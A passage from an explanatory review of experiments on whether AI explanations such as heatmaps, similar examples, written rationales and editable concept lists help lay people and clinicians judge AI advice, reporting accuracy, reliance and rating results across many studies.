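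People were worst at predicting the network's errors. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, but only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of the animals it missed. A user who can't anticipate the AI's errors has little basis for overriding it.

The heatmaps did change what people noticed. When participants listed what the network responded to, 83.9% of the features named by those with heatmaps were things a heatmap can mark, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% for those without. Participants without heatmaps more often mentioned general properties such as background and colour. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that heatmaps may draw attention away from properties such as brightness and contrast, which can affect the network's answer but don't belong to any one part of the image.

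### Where heatmaps help and where they don't

Colin and colleagues tested six heatmap methods on three classifiers, with about 240 people for each classifier. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers to seven new images without heatmaps. Each group of about 30 saw one type of heatmap, no heatmap or an uninformative map during the study phase. The uninformative map marked parts of the image that stand out to the eye, regardless of what the classifier had used. The researchers included it to test whether any map would help by making people pay more attention.

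The three classifiers posed different problems:

- One was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to look at the background, such as snow or grass.
- One sorted leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape.
- One had to tell kit foxes from red foxes and was wrong on half the images that participants saw.

The table shows the average share of correct predictions over the three tests for some of the groups.

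| | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Uninformative map | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points when the classifier was relying on the background. For the leaves, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient method raised it by about 10 points, and Grad-CAM's smaller gain could be due to chance. None of the six methods detectably improved accuracy for the foxes.

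Colin and colleagues attribute this to the limit noted in the first section, that a heatmap doesn't show how the network used the highlighted area. People can easily interpret a highlighted patch of snow without that information, but not the highlighted ears of two similar foxes. Colin and colleagues also found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked more alike, which supports their explanation. The explanation is plausible but not conclusive, because the three tasks differed in other ways too.

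These results support using heatmaps to find certain faults, especially a classifier's reliance on the wrong part of an image.

### When people make the decision themselves

Buçinca and colleagues compared a proxy task with a real decision. Both tasks used photographs of 24 meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a given share of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, 102 other people judged the meals themselves, most of them with the AI's advice.

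The AI explained its answers either by showing four similar meals or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. Everyone in the proxy task saw both kinds of explanation, as did 65 people in the decision task.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Trusted this AI more | 58% | 42% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Making the decision** | | |
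| Trusted this AI more | 35% | 65% |
| Found this AI more helpful | 32% | 68% |
| Right when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preference reversed between the two tasks. In the decision task, they preferred the list of ingredients, even though they caught fewer of the AI's errors with it. The proxy task results didn't show this difference in usefulness, since people predicted the AI equally well with both explanations. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results.

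Ratings did match performance in a simpler comparison. People who saw explanations rated the AI as more helpful than people who saw only its answers (3.78 against 3.26 out of 5), and they made the correct decision more often (74% against 68%). However, only 19 people saw the answers alone.

The popular explanation was not necessarily the worse choice. Overall accuracy was similar with both, because people followed slightly more of the AI's right answers when they saw the ingredients. That difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the accuracy formula from the first section implies that showing the ingredients would lead to more correct decisions whenever the AI was right more than about 83% of the time.

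Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks gave different results because people have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer, but can ignore it when making their own decision. In a small follow-up, 11 people made the decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people in the proxy task had, which fits this view. Talking through each decision may have made them think harder than they normally would, so think-aloud sessions can also misrepresent ordinary use.

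More recent work has also found a gap between satisfaction and performance. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, taught 189 people to choose the best age to claim US Social Security retirement benefits. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each. One group got no explanations, another got explanations that added no information, and a third got explanations that showed how the best age depends on the person's circumstances. All three groups then solved ten cases without help.

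People were about equally satisfied with the empty and the useful explanations, but those who received useful ones made smaller errors in the test. Compared with no explanation, the useful explanations led to higher bonus payments for accuracy, but the difference in average error could be due to chance.

### Mathematical metrics choose a different winner

Some evaluations of heatmaps involve no users. A common metric, deletion, blacks out pixels, starting with those the heatmap marks as most important, and records how far the classifier's score falls. The steeper the fall, the better the heatmap is rated. Other metrics measure how concise a heatmap is, how much it changes when the image changes slightly, or how much of its colour lies on the object.

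*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared such metrics with ratings and user performance for three methods. Grad-CAM puts soft patches of colour over the photograph. Guided Backpropagation is a gradient method that keeps only positive contributions, and its maps look like outline drawings. LIME alters sections of the image to see which ones affect the answer, then displays the important ones.

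Each of the 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology, saw one type of heatmap. For each of 12 kinds of object, they looked at three photographs with heatmaps and estimated what percentage of such photographs the classifier would get right. They also predicted whether it would be right on each of six more photographs.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME | Best |
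|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 | No clear difference |
| Trust in the heatmaps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 | No clear difference |
| Average error in estimating accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points | Grad-CAM |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% | Grad-CAM, clearly ahead only of LIME |
| Mathematical metrics won, out of seven | 2 | 4 | 1 | Guided Backpropagation |

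The ratings gave no reason to prefer any of the methods, and the mathematical metrics favoured one that was not the best for users. Grad-CAM's advantage was small and may be partly due to presentation. Its colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME showed the photograph only faintly and Guided Backpropagation left it out, although everyone could see the original above the heatmap. The study also had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether any of the three methods helped. Predictions for single photographs were only slightly better than guessing.

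Kares and colleagues also checked whether people estimated accuracy better when a heatmap scored well on a metric. Seven metrics and three heatmap methods gave 21 possible links. Five were significant in the expected direction and seven in the opposite direction. For example, people did better with Grad-CAM and LIME heatmaps that changed more after small changes to the image, even though such changes worsen the score on that metric. Each link was tested on only 12 kinds of object, so other differences between the objects could have produced some of these results.

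Deletion did somewhat better, with links in the expected direction for two of the three methods. But in earlier experiments by Colin and colleagues, heatmaps that scored well on deletion were, if anything, less useful to people. Developers therefore can't assume that improving a heatmap's deletion score will help users.

### What ratings are good for

Ratings are most useful for finding out whether people would want to use an aid and why they might stop. Schuff and colleagues cite research on ordinary interfaces which found that users preferred a slower input method as long as it was no more than 20% slower. Measuring only time would have favoured the faster method, which fewer people wanted.

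Designers can also learn what to fix from participants' comments. In the loan study, ten of the participants who saw the bar chart said they needed more insight into why each attribute had its weight. Computer logs can also record how often people open an explanation and how long they spend on it, two of the measures described in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*.

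Ratings of effort need more careful interpretation. Participants in the loan study found decisions easier when the AI was highly confident, but they were also more likely to follow it, even when it was wrong. An aid can also feel unhelpful because it makes people think harder. Schuff and colleagues describe a study of university teaching in which students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt that they had learned less. The researchers attributed this to the extra mental effort, which students mistook for a sign of poor learning. The thinking-first designs in the previous section, which people found more complex, may be underrated for the same reason.

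Ratings of a specific skill can match performance better than ratings of general trust. Schuff and colleagues asked 200 people to predict the answers of a program that judged the sentiment of texts. People who found the program more predictable made better predictions, while people who trusted it more made worse ones. However, adding explanations changed how predictable the program seemed without changing how well people predicted it. When the researchers made its answers more random, people's predictions got worse, but they found the program no less predictable.

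## Randomised experiments with visual explanations

The most direct way to test whether an explanation improves decisions is to have people make the decisions and randomly assign who sees the explanation. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and interest, so a clear difference between them probably comes from the aid. However, it does not make up for a poorly chosen comparison group, so the most important comparison is still with people who see only the AI's prediction.

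### Sound, faulty and random heatmaps

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, ran an early experiment of this kind with 1,058 people recruited online. Each participant guessed the ages of people in about ten photographs of faces. The AI, a neural network, was about as accurate as people but often disagreed with them, so its advice could affect their guesses.

The researchers wanted to know whether the quality of a heatmap makes a difference. They therefore showed the same network's predictions with three kinds of heatmap:

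- Sound heatmaps came from the network that made the predictions. They mostly marked the eyes, lines on the face, and the area around the nose and mouth.
- Spurious heatmaps came from a second network. The researchers had trained it on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age, so its heatmaps often marked the background as well as the face.
- Random heatmaps marked blobs near the edge of the photograph and had nothing to do with any network.

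Two more groups saw no heatmap but received the prediction in a different form. For one group, the AI was presented as a fallible teammate called Pat, with a cartoon robot. The other saw a range of ages, such as 27 to 29, instead of a single number.

| | Average error (years) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10.0 | 9.4 to 10.5 |
| Prediction only | 8.4 | 7.8 to 9.0 |
| Prediction and sound heatmap | 8.0 | 7.5 to 8.5 |
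| Prediction and spurious heatmap | 8.5 | 8.0 to 9.1 |
| Prediction and random heatmap | 8.7 | 8.1 to 9.2 |
| Prediction from "Pat" | 8.0 | 7.6 to 8.5 |
| Prediction as a range | 8.0 | 7.4 to 8.5 |
| The AI alone | 8.5 | 8.3 to 8.7 |

The prediction reduced the average error by 1.6 years. Sound heatmaps reduced it by another 0.4 years, which could be due to chance, and the cartoon robot did just as well. Chu and colleagues had planned to collect enough guesses for a 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference between groups. The experiment therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, but it could easily have missed a benefit of a few months.

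The three heatmaps ranked as one would expect if quality mattered a little, but none of the differences between them was significant. Faulty heatmaps also did not clearly reduce people's reliance on the AI, which the researchers measured as the distance between a person's guess and the prediction. The margins of error are wide, however. Sound heatmaps could have drawn guesses up to 1.08 years closer to the prediction, and random ones could have pushed them up to 1.48 years further away. Either effect would change that distance by 30% to 40%.

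Afterwards, participants rated how understandable and reasonable the explanations were. Sound heatmaps scored 5.37 out of 7, spurious ones 5.05 and random ones 4.71. People evidently found it hard to recognise a meaningless heatmap, although the scores are partly due to the question's wording. It combined ease of understanding with reasonableness, and a blob in the corner may be easy to understand without being reasonable. Some participants noticed the problem but kept following the AI. One wrote that the AI was bad at recognising faces but "the ages sound mostly correct".

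Heatmaps shown without predictions also made little difference. A general guide worked better. Before one group started, the researchers showed them a page of sample heatmaps and told them which parts of a face matter most, then reminded them at every photograph. After adjustment for differences between people and photographs, this guide reduced the error by 1.2 years, while showing the prediction reduced it by 1.8 years. People could apparently use advice about where to look, but adding a heatmap for each face had no measurable further benefit.

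### Showing similar examples

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared heatmaps with nearest-example displays. Each of their 320 lay participants judged 30 photographs, accepting or rejecting the label that an image classifier had given. About half the participants saw pictures from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories of objects and animals, and the rest saw only dogs and had to judge the breed. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence, a definition of the label and three random photographs of that category. Most participants also saw one visual aid:

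- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- an Extremal Perturbation heatmap, which marks the parts of the image that best preserve the classifier's score for its answer
- an object map, which marks the main object in the photograph and takes no account of the classifier
- the three photographs most similar to the one in question, chosen from the training pictures in the category the classifier had picked.

| | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
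|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown similar photographs did significantly better than people shown Grad-CAM or the object map. Nguyen and colleagues do not report a significant advantage for similar photographs over the AI's confidence alone. On dog breeds, people shown either similar photographs or Extremal Perturbation were significantly less accurate than people shown only the AI's confidence.

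The mix of photographs strongly affects these scores. The classifier labelled a third of them correctly and another third incorrectly, and the researchers had slightly altered the remaining third to fool it. A participant who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any of the dog groups did.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore also estimated how people would do on unaltered photographs in their usual proportions. On ImageNet, the group shown only confidence scored 84.8%, and the best heatmap group scored 88.8%. On dog breeds, the group shown similar photographs scored highest, at 82.9%. Every other group scored below the 81.1% achieved by a simple rule that accepts any label above a set level of confidence.

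Similar photographs were among the worst aids for dog breeds in one calculation and the best in the other. Much of this difference comes from the altered photographs. When the classifier mistook one breed for another, its three examples often showed dogs that a lay person could not tell from the right breed, which made the wrong label look convincing. In ordinary photographs the classifier is usually right, so accepting more of its labels improves people's accuracy. The second calculation, however, depends heavily on a single set of 50 easy photographs, which carries about 71% of the weight in the dog score.

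A heatmap can help people for reasons other than what it shows about the AI. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, people who saw the object map also did better than people who saw confidence alone, even though the map contained no information about the classifier. The map may have helped them find the object in a cluttered picture. It may also have made them more cautious, since they rejected more labels than other participants.

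The researchers repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine learning specialists. The six who saw similar photographs averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%. This difference fits the results for lay people, but one or two unusual participants could have produced it.

Other experiments confirm that examples can be persuasive when the AI is wrong. Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, asked 1,200 people to tell apart three species of wild bee that differ mainly in body colour and fuzziness. Participants identified ten photographs alone, then ten with AI, then ten more alone. In the AI round, one group saw only the AI's answer and another also saw its confidence. Two groups saw the answer with "concept" displays, which marked sample patches of typical features as relevant or not, and two saw it with similar photographs.

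All six groups became more accurate with the AI, and by similar amounts. They differed in how often they agreed with its wrong answers:

| | Agreement with wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 47.3% |
| Answer and confidence | 52.3% |
| Concept displays (two versions) | 45.3% and 47.7% |
| Similar photographs (two versions) | 63.0% and 69.1% |

The similar photographs in both experiments came only from the category the AI had chosen. They can expose an error when that category looks clearly different from the picture, as it often does with ImageNet's varied objects. When the categories are bees or dogs that look nearly identical, the photographs mostly make the AI's answer look right. Adding examples of the AI's second choice would at least let people compare the two categories.

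The bee experiment also tested whether people learn to do the task themselves from explanations. Participants did no better in the last round than in the first, with or without explanations. Careless answers may have hidden some learning. Participants earned 6 cents per set of tasks, and Chiaburu and colleagues excluded only those with fewer than three right answers in a round, although guessing among three species gives 3.3 right answers on average.

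*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* tested heatmap-style explanations, examples, and the two together with 274 participants. None of these improved reliance compared with the AI's advice alone. Examples lowered relative self-reliance, but they seemed to make the AI easier to interpret.

Better-chosen examples may reduce this problem. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), two groups rated how correct an AI's answers were. One saw ordinary nearest examples, and the other saw examples selected partly by the features that influenced the AI's answers. The second group gave wrong answers lower ratings (2.49 against 2.83) and right answers almost the same ratings (4.33 against 4.35). They also took about 13 seconds per judgment, against 16 for the first group. Ratings of how helpful the examples were did not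 show this improvement in spotting errors.

### Confidence without accuracy

In the staged Raven experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the students' accuracy rose when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only when they then saw the explanation. Both increases were statistically significant. Accuracy fell slightly after the explanation, but not significantly. The students earned 10 shekels for every right answer, so they had a reason to use the explanations well.

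When students' first answers differed from the AI's, there was little sign that the explanations improved their judgment. In cases where the AI was right, 64.8% of the students' answers were right after they saw its answer, and 62.0% after they saw the explanation. In cases where the AI was wrong, 33.7% were right at both stages. That percentage should have risen if the explanations had helped students recognise the AI's errors.

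Students who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's conflicting answer. Students switched 81.8% of the time when their initial confidence was lowest and 35.9% when it was highest. An aid that raises confidence without improving accuracy could therefore make people harder to correct later, although the experiment did not test this.

The design leaves some doubt about what raised the students' confidence. Everyone saw an explanation at the third stage, so no group simply looked at the puzzle again, and the extra time might also have made people more confident. The students also saw a misleading figure for the AI's past accuracy, about 76%. This was a rough average of two models' scores. A specialised network solved 87.9% of a large set of test puzzles, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 10 of 16.

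People's confidence can also stay the same while their accuracy falls. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of displaying the same information in an augmented-reality headset, which adds computer images to the wearer's view of a real place. Both displays included the AI's suggestions but didn't explain them, so the experiment tests how the way data is displayed affects reliance, not the effect of adding an explanation.

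The 32 participants stood in a two-floor building and had 20 seconds to choose the coffee machine that would get them a cup soonest, given the walk and the queue. In some rounds they saw a flat map of each floor, and in others an "X-ray" view that showed the machines and queues at full size through the walls. Participants earned one point for choosing the best of the four machines, half a point for either of the middle two and none for the worst. A simulated AI suggested the best machine in five of every eight rounds, one of the middle two in two rounds and the worst in one.

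| | Flat map | X-ray view |
|---|---|---|
| Median score without AI | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Median score with AI | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Poor suggestions accepted (of three) | 0.72 | 1.41 |
| Suggestions rejected for something worse (of eight) | 0.84 | 1.63 |

Participants chose worse machines with the X-ray view than with the map, but were no less confident. Liu and colleagues had expected the X-ray view to help, because people would not have to translate a map into the space around them. Participants accepted almost half of the poor suggestions with the X-ray view, compared with about a quarter with the map. With the X-ray view, right suggestions raised their scores and wrong ones lowered them, but neither had a detectable effect with the map.

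The researchers describe the main problem as over-reliance, since people accepted poor suggestions more often than random choice would predict. But with the X-ray view, people also rejected good suggestions more often than with the map, and they chose worse even without AI. A simpler explanation is that the view made the options harder to judge. Participants said that machines behind a wall looked close even when the walk was long, and that figures in a queue hid one another. With the map, 22 of the 32 participants preferred to choose first and then consult the AI, whereas people using the X-ray view often started from the AI's suggestion.

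The X-ray view did have one advantage, which was that participants were better at pointing to where their chosen machine was. It might therefore suit tasks where people choose a place and then have to find their way there.

### Four kinds of help with puzzles

The second Raven experiment by Cohen and colleagues compared separate groups. None of the additions to the AI's answer brought a measurable gain over showing the answer alone, but two of the groups reached similar accuracy in different ways.

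Students with written explanations followed 84.2% of the AI's right answers and found the right answer in 16.2% of the cases it got wrong. Those who saw its probability for each option followed 75.8% and recovered from 37.5% of its errors. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles, so the accuracy formula gives

written explanations: 0.6 × 84.2% + 0.4 × 16.2% = 57.0%

probabilities: 0.6 × 75.8% + 0.4 × 37.5% = 60.5%

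If these rates stayed the same with a more accurate AI, written explanations would be the better aid once the AI was right more than about 72% of the time. The ranking of the two aids therefore depends on the AI's accuracy, which the researchers set when they picked the puzzles.

The difference in error recovery is large but uncertain. Each group saw only 80 wrong answers (four for each of 20 students), and the test across all four groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). A larger experiment might well have found an effect. The two groups also saw answers from different AI models and solved different sets of puzzles, so the difference might have come from the errors themselves.

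Students rated the probability display highest for understanding, clarity and trust, although only the difference in clarity was significant. Heatmaps had the lowest average rating on all three. In this study, at least, the ratings did not favour a less accurate group.

The best result came from a hypothetical rule that took some decisions away from people. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accepting the AI's first choice whenever it led the second by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise keeping the student's answer, would have scored 69.5%. Students who saw the same probabilities scored 60.5%, even though they had the information they needed to apply such a rule. The researchers set the threshold before looking at the students' results, which makes the comparison fairer, but they tried the rule on only one group and ten puzzles.

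### Where written explanations helped

The third experiment by Cohen and colleagues is the clearest success. Eighty students answered ten logic questions from the American law school admission test, again with an AI that was right on six. Every group saw answers from the same model, ChatGPT-5, so the groups are easier to compare than in the puzzle experiment. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the AI's own explanations, explanations based on a commercial study guide, or the AI's probability for each option.

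| | Right answers followed | Errors recovered | Accuracy | Clarity (1 to 5) | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | n/a | n/a |
| AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 4.40 | 4.45 |
| Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 3.70 | 3.80 |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 3.74 | 4.00 |

AI-written explanations raised accuracy by 24 points compared with the answer alone. People followed more of the AI's right answers, which added 0.6 × (89.2 − 62.5), or 16 points, and recovered from more of its errors, which added 0.4 × (47.5 − 27.5), or 8 points. Because both rates rose, the explanations would have helped whatever the AI's accuracy, provided the rates held. In this experiment, the same group came first in both ratings and accuracy.

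Only the students with AI-written explanations scored above the AI's 60%. This doesn't establish human-AI synergy, because no group worked without AI and the students might have done well alone. They also failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

The evidence is stronger for accuracy than for error recovery. Accuracy was significantly higher with AI-written explanations than in each of the other three conditions. For recovery, Cohen and colleagues report only an overall test, and its figures are identical to those for accuracy, so one set may be a copying error. Both results come from only ten questions, and the AI got only four of them wrong.

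Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations helped here but not with the puzzles because these questions are themselves written arguments, whereas a puzzle-solver has to translate words back into shapes. This is the same idea as cognitive fit. The content of the explanations probably mattered too. The researchers had asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on every answer choice, so readers could compare the reasons for each option and check them against the question. Probabilities were of little use because ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high one to a wrong answer. The experiments also used different AI models, so we cannot tell which of these differences was decisive.

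A written explanation is less useful when the reader cannot check it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people make 20 predictions each. Half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income, and half predicted whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Three quarters also saw an explanation in neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

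None of the explanations detectably changed accuracy. They did change how often people followed the AI, but only the neutral version raised this significantly compared with the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive version had less effect on this, perhaps because people found it overdone. It also made them slower to decide.

Marusich and colleagues then split the cases by whether the AI was right. Without explanations, people followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some sense of when to trust the AI. With explanations, they relied on it more, but much of the increase came from following wrong predictions. This would explain why following a fairly accurate AI more often did not improve the results. The finding is tentative because the researchers had not planned this analysis. It is still notable because participants learned the right answer after every decision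 and could have discovered that the explanations were unreliable.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested another way of explaining the AI's advice. The 240 participants judged whether a used car's asking price was reasonable or too high. Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict, and half also saw two more verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the technical details. The researchers expected people to become more careful when these two differed.

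Instead, the separate verdicts made people follow the AI more. They accepted 74.7% of its right answers, up from 69.8%, and corrected 35.8% of its wrong ones, down from 41.9%. The change came from cars on which the two verdicts agreed. Disagreement had no detectable effect on people's decisions. Overall accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

The researchers picked cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore did not make an error less likely, but participants had no way of knowing this. The experiment shows that people treat agreement as evidence. The harm may be smaller in a system where agreement does make errors less likely, because following the AI when its verdicts agree would then be sensible.

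### Explanations that people can correct

Unlike a heatmap, a concept bottleneck model gives the user something to mark as wrong. It first predicts whether each of a short list of named features is present, then computes its answer from those features alone. A user who sees "striped chest: yes" can check this against the bird. In some versions, the user can also change the entry, which updates the model's answer.

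Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this in two experiments. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, using features such as time pressure or a request to open an attachment. In the other, 342 people distinguished two sparrow species using six visual features. Each person judged ten items, and the AI got eight of them right.

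| Accuracy | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 73% |
| AI's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and list of features | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable list | 83% | 83% |

Both lists raised accuracy significantly compared with no AI, but neither was significantly better than the bare answer. With sparrows, only the two lists raised accuracy significantly over working alone. This does not show that the lists were better than the bare answer, because the direct comparison found no clear difference.

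The email experiment provides the better evidence that a list of features can help people catch errors. When the AI was wrong, people with the fixed list were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer (p = 0.047). The accuracy formula implies that both groups followed about 87% of the AI's right answers, so people with the list did not reject more good advice. The result was only just significant, and it did not recur in the sparrow experiment, where the AI helped mainly when it was right.

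Bogani and colleagues put more weight on people who used the editing feature. About a third of those with an editable list never changed it. Excluding them raises accuracy with the editable list to 86% for sparrows, significantly above the 79% for the answer alone. But this comparison is no longer randomised. People who edit the list may be more careful in general, and the answer-only group still includes its careless members. The researchers reply that diligence alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the same exclusion made no difference with emails. This supports their case, but diligence may matter more in an unfamiliar task that requires a close look at each picture.

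People used the lists much as the designers intended. With sparrows, they changed 33% of the features that the AI had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. With emails, where it is often debatable whether a message conveys "time pressure", they changed 22% and 9%, and editing did not improve accuracy. In both experiments, people who edited were less inclined than the answer-only group to say that the AI could outperform a novice. Seeing an AI's mistakes may lower people's opinion of it even when the aid that reveals them helps people decide.

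*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested editable features on a smaller scale. Among lay people, the AI's accuracy made the largest difference, and editing helped only when the AI was inaccurate. In a separate test with experts, accuracy was 75% with the editable list alone and 81.7% with heatmaps added, but with so few participants this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

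## Studies with doctors and other professionals

Most participants in the experiments so far had no special training in the task. Doctors have years of training, so they should be better at noticing when an AI's answer or explanation makes no medical sense. Researchers usually test this in reader studies, where they compare clinicians' diagnoses of a set of images with reference diagnoses.

### When the explanation can be wrong too

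*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested each combination of right or wrong AI diagnosis and good or bad explanation with 85 medical students and doctors. The study mainly recruited people who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists.

Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, the AI suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. The suggestion came with no explanation for 20 of the X-rays, a Grad-CAM heatmap for another 20, a written explanation for another 20, and both for the remaining 20. Participants believed they were using four different AI models, but the same network made all the suggestions.

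Beforehand, three radiologists had judged whether each suggestion was right and rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. An explanation can be correct in this sense even if the diagnosis is wrong. For example, it might accurately describe a cloudy patch in the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median rating, which gave four combinations:

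| | More correct explanation | Less correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | Helped people accept the advice, and they most often called the finding "definitely present" | Made people doubt good advice. Accuracy with text alone was 6.6 points higher than with heatmaps alone and 5.7 points higher than with both |
| **AI wrong** | Misled people. With text alone, they were 10.1 points more likely to accept the wrong advice than with no explanation | Helped people notice the error. Those who rightly rejected the advice rated heatmaps as more useful the less correct they were |

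Across all the X-rays, these effects cancelled out, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. Written explanations did the most harm when the AI was wrong. Accuracy on those X-rays was 7.3 points lower with text alone than with text and a heatmap.

Accuracy was highest when participants saw both and the explanation matched the advice in quality. It was then 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. This gain remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, though some of their other results did not. When explanation and advice did not match in quality, accuracy with heatmaps fell by 4.9 points.

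A designer cannot show only the matching explanations without knowing when the AI is wrong. Matches may be more common in ordinary use than in this study, though. Explanations of wrong advice usually contain less correct information, but Kayser and colleagues chose cases to cover all levels of explanation quality as evenly as possible. So showing text and heatmaps together might work better in practice than it did here.

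Participants' preferences did not reflect these risks. On average, they ranked the model with written explanations first and the model with heatmaps last, behind the model with no explanation. They also thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations.

Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) considered heatmaps and confidence scores essential. One said a heatmap "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw". The experiments with lay people showed that an aid can raise confidence without improving accuracy.

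### Deliberately biased models

Heatmaps helped lay people recognise that the husky classifier relied on the background. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested a medical equivalent in a 2023 trial, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read short descriptions of patients with respiratory failure, looked at the patients' X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw two cases without AI, three with advice from a reasonably accurate model, and three with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the participants also saw heatmaps.

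One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmaps marked signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The radiology news site AuntMinnie gives the other results in *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
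| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Heatmaps recovered about 2 points of that loss, but this could be due to chance because the 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 points would leave over a third of the original loss.

The clinicians surely knew that pneumonia affects the lungs, so a lack of medical knowledge cannot explain this result. They may not have known what the heatmap meant. According to AuntMinnie, 66.7% of them were unaware that an AI could be systematically biased by patient characteristics. They could also do their task without studying the heatmap, unlike the people who had to predict the husky classifier's answers.

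According to the University of Michigan, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of AI models transparent enough for clinicians to review. This trial gives little reason to think that heatmaps alone make such a review effective. Training clinicians to read them might help, but the trial did not test that.

### Marked regions or a typical example

An experiment published in the journal *Radiology* in 2024 compared two other visual explanations. The 220 participants were 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, most of them still in training. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI that was right on six.

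Half the doctors saw local explanations, which drew a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The others saw global explanations, which showed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

| | Box on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Right diagnosis when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
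| Average time spent on the advice | 19 seconds | 23 seconds |

The boxes significantly improved accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, accuracy was slightly lower with the boxes, but that difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, the accuracy formula from the first section implies that boxes would still be the better choice for any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time.

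But the boxes do not seem to have helped doctors judge the advice. Doctors who saw them adopted the AI's diagnosis more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. The boxes may have helped mainly because they led doctors to follow an AI that was usually right. Every doctor saw one of the two explanations, so the experiment also cannot show whether either was better than the diagnosis alone.

Although accuracy differed between the two explanations, there was no detectable difference in how useful doctors rated the AI or how confident they were in their own diagnoses.

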